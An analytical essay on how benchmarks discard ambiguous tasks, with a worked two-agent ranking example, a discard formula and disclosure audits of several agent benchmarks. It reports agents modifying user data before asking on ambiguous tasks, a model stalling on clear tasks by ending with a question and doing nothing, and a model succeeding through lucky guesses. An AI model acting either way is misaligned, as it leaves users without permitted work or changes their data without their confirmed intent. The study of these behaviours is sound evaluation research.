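Removing ambiguous tasks, such as the expense task with two drafts, by definition also removes cases where the agent should ask.

Filtering can also remove tasks where the agent should do nothing. If raters have to write down a goal, some will invent one even when no help is needed. Their answers will then differ, and the task may be dropped for low agreement. A benchmark can avoid this by letting raters answer "no action needed", just as KnowU-Bench lets agents stay silent.

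These losses can affect a comparison between agents if the agents that are good at acting are not also good at holding back. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues found that the two abilities are largely independent. They tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back, so an agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the right decision on both tasks in only 59.5% of pairs. A benchmark without tasks where the agent should hold back therefore leaves out an ability that its other scores don't predict well.

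In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents changed data before asking in 38.8% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks that called for a question first. On clear tasks, where no question was needed, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 17.3% of its runs by ending with a question and changing nothing, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that asks often may score well on ambiguous tasks but poorly on clear ones, so the mix of tasks can affect how agents rank.

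### How discarding can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents attempt all 100 tasks in the invented batch, with a simulated user available to answer questions. Agent A always acts on its best guess, while Agent B asks when it is unsure. Asking and then doing what the user wants counts as a success on an ambiguous task, but asking on a recoverable task counts as a failure because the agent could have worked out the goal.

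| Tasks | Number | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signposted | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Recoverable | 45 | 80% | 70% |
| Ambiguous | 30 | 40% | 90% |
| All | 100 | 73% | 83.5% |

If a perfect filter keeps only the recoverable tasks, A leads B 80% to 70%, but on the whole batch B leads 83.5% to 73%. Both results are correct, because A is better at inferring a goal when there is enough evidence, while B handles the full mix of tasks better.

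A few ambiguous tasks can change which agent ranks higher. On average, B completes half a task more than A for each ambiguous task, while A completes a tenth of a task more than B for each recoverable one. With 45 recoverable tasks, nine ambiguous tasks produce a tie, and more than nine put B ahead.

The general formula, which Li gives for filters that remove whole tasks, is

*D*(all) = (1 − *W*) × *D*(kept) + *W* × *D*(discarded)

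Here *W* is the share of tasks discarded and each *D* is A's lead over B. In the example, A leads by 10 points on the 45 tasks kept, and B leads by 27.3 points on the 55 discarded. The formula gives 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 27.3, or −10.5, so B leads by 10.5 points on the whole batch. With the same results on the kept tasks, B would lead overall if it led by more than 8.2 points on the discarded ones.

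The result in this example depends on how the benchmark scores an agent that stops to ask a question. If there were no user to answer and such a run scored zero, B might score zero on all the ambiguous tasks. A would then lead B by 73% to 56.5% on the whole batch. Keeping ambiguous tasks corrects the bias only if the scoring also rewards the right response to them.

There is little real evidence that discarding tasks changes which of two systems scores higher. The best check uses SWE-bench Verified, the 500 code-repair tasks left after human reviewers went through 1,699 and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. Li compared 276 pairs of systems on the 500 tasks and on all 1,699. Only two pairs changed order, no more than would typically change if 500 tasks were chosen at random, and neither change was statistically reliable.

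This suggests that removing unclear tasks needn't change a ranking. But SWE-bench scores an agent by running tests on its code and doesn't reward asking about an unclear description. In the invented example, the ranking reverses because B earns credit for asking, so the SWE-bench result doesn't rule out such a reversal on benchmarks that reward questions.

### How much benchmarks disclose

Applying this formula requires knowing how many tasks were discarded. It also helps to know why they were discarded, as *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. In this navigation benchmark, a simulated robot hears a request such as "I need something to warm this food" and has to find the right object without being told its name. The researchers generated 17,624 sets of requests and selected 500. They excluded requests that fitted several objects because they wanted to test inference, not "arbitrary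 tie-breaking".

Qian and colleagues present the ratio of 35 candidates to each accepted task as a sign of how strict their quality gate is. But they also selected for a balance of rooms and object types, and the pool contained four sets of requests for each view of an object, so many of the discarded requests may have been valid but redundant. They give counts by reason only for the 27 tasks replaced in a final audit, 17 because the target wasn't unique and 10 because of visual problems. Those 17 tasks had already passed a selection meant to exclude them, which suggests that ambiguity is easy to miss.

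*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for automatic judges of computer use, not for agents that infer goals. Each candidate paired an instruction with a recording of a person at work. In 850 candidates the recording was meant to satisfy the instruction, and in another 850 it wasn't. Reviewers dropped 327 of the intended successes because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, and kept all the intended failures. This reduced the share of intended successes from 50% to 38%.

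Lù and colleagues publish this count, so readers can see that all the discarded recordings were successes. The researchers average a judge's accuracy on successes with its accuracy on failures, so the changed proportions don't distort the main score. But averaging can't correct for the kind of success that was lost. The disputed recordings were probably harder to judge than those that remained, so the benchmark may overstate how well judges recognise success.

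*MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a set of coding tasks from mobile apps, reports exclusions by reason. Of 541 candidates, reviewers excluded 47 for a vague description, 37 for insufficient information, and 99 for inadequate tests, including 55 that also had a bad description. Counting each task once, these figures cover 128 tasks, but the paper reports 134 exclusions, so six are unexplained.

Two computer-use benchmarks treat unclear tasks as defects to remove. In describing its data collection, *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't report how many unclear tasks its contractor removed. It keeps subgoals that turn out to be impossible, since users sometimes ask for things that can't be done. The same reasoning would justify keeping some unclear tasks, because users also make unclear requests.

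In *OS-MAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused tasks from the earlier benchmark OSWorld. They excluded tasks that were redundant, focused narrowly on one program's interface, or were infeasible, a category that covers ambiguous descriptions and open-ended solutions. In one excluded task, the agent had to convert a PowerPoint presentation to video and play it. The paper doesn't report how many tasks were excluded for each reason. The total number excluded is also uncertain, because the paper gives the number of tasks kept from OSWorld as 255 in two places and 296 in another.

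The table shows how much the discarded tasks could matter in each case. The last column gives the lead that the trailing agent would need on the discarded tasks to cancel a 10-point deficit on the kept ones, assuming the score is a simple average over tasks.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Kept | Counts by reason | Opposite lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentionNav, by Qian and colleagues | 17,624 | 500 | Final replacements only | 0.3 points |
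| AgentHorizon, by Lù and colleagues | 1,700 | 1,373 | Unresolved doubts | 42 points |
| *MobileDev-Bench* | 541 | 407 | Yes | 30 points |
| OS-MAP's reused tasks, by Chen and colleagues | 369 | 255 or 296 | No | 22 or 41 points |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Not given | 305 | No | Unknown |

The figure for IntentionNav may be less alarming than it looks, because it counts every unused request as part of the population of interest. If most were surplus copies of accepted requests, agents would probably perform about as well on them as on the 500. Only a count of unused requests by reason for exclusion could show how many differed substantially from the accepted ones.

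### Keeping the discarded tasks useful

The easiest remedy is to publish the discarded tasks with the reasons for removing them, since reviewers already make these decisions and only need to record them. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), for example, assigns each rejected geometry problem to the first criterion it failed, so that the percentages add up to 100. It reports that 23.3% of candidates had an invalid diagram and 56% passed every criterion. This format hides any later faults. A task rejected for a broken file might also be ambiguous, so it is better to list every fault that reviewers find and mark the main one.

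The published reason for discarding a task with an unstated goal should include the goals that raters named, so that readers can see whether raters split evenly between two goals or gave scattered answers. If publishing the discarded tasks would reveal too much about a private test set, its maker can publish the counts and a few examples.

Published reasons for discarding tasks can still be wrong, so the maker should also have new raters check a sample of the discards. They should have more time than the original raters and, for specialist tasks, relevant experience. Mixing in some accepted tasks keeps the new raters from assuming that every task is faulty, and shows how often they would reject a task that the original raters kept.

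A modest sample is enough to detect a serious problem. If new raters can recover the goal in 10 of 50 randomly chosen discards, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 11% to 33%, or between 34 and 99 good tasks lost in a pool of 300 discards. Gupta and MacAvaney also rechecked 50 queries and found 35 answerable, which gives an interval of about 56% to 81%. Running agents on the same sample, as Li also suggests, shows whether the losses affect a comparison.

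Another remedy is to keep more tasks and report scores by agreement level. In the two-agent example, separate scores for signposted, recoverable and ambiguous tasks show where each agent is strong. A reader who expects many unclear requests can give more weight to the scores on ambiguous tasks. The maker still has to check each task's context for instructions, because agreement levels can't distinguish signposted tasks from recoverable ones.

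Separate rows also contain fewer tasks, which makes differences between agents less certain. If each agent attempts the 45 recoverable tasks once and the agents' results are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on A's 10-point lead is roughly 18 points, so that lead could easily be chance. B's 50-point lead on the 30 ambiguous tasks is unlikely to be chance.

When a task really does support two goals, the most promising alternative to discarding it is to make asking for clarification the correct response. The task then tests an ability that the benchmark would otherwise miss, but it needs a new checker, because one that looks only at the final result can reward guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), which gives agents first-person images along with website tasks, one model, Terra, reached the correct final state in 23 of 28 runs on tasks designed to need clarification. In 20 of those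 23 runs, at least two items still fitted the request when Terra made its choice, so most of its successes were guesses that happened to match the answer key.

The checker should instead test whether the agent asked a relevant question before doing anything that depended on the answer. Each task should also have a clear version, so that an agent can't succeed by always asking. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, reports how often agents ask on the ambiguous versions and on the clear ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately underspecifies half the tasks in its test sets and labels each one accordingly.

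Both projects create ambiguity by altering clear tasks, but discarded tasks often have no clear version. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) left out naturally vague software issues for this reason and wrote vague versions of clear issues instead. A clear version of the expense task is easy to write, because the user only has to mention Lisbon. For a vague software issue, somebody may have to guess what its author wanted, and the guess could be wrong.

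Tasks should get their new ratings before they are relabelled as ones where the agent must ask, since low agreement doesn't prove that asking is right. If clerks all recognise the goal and students don't, an agent working for a finance department should recognise it too. Relabelling that task would penalise an agent for understanding the goal.
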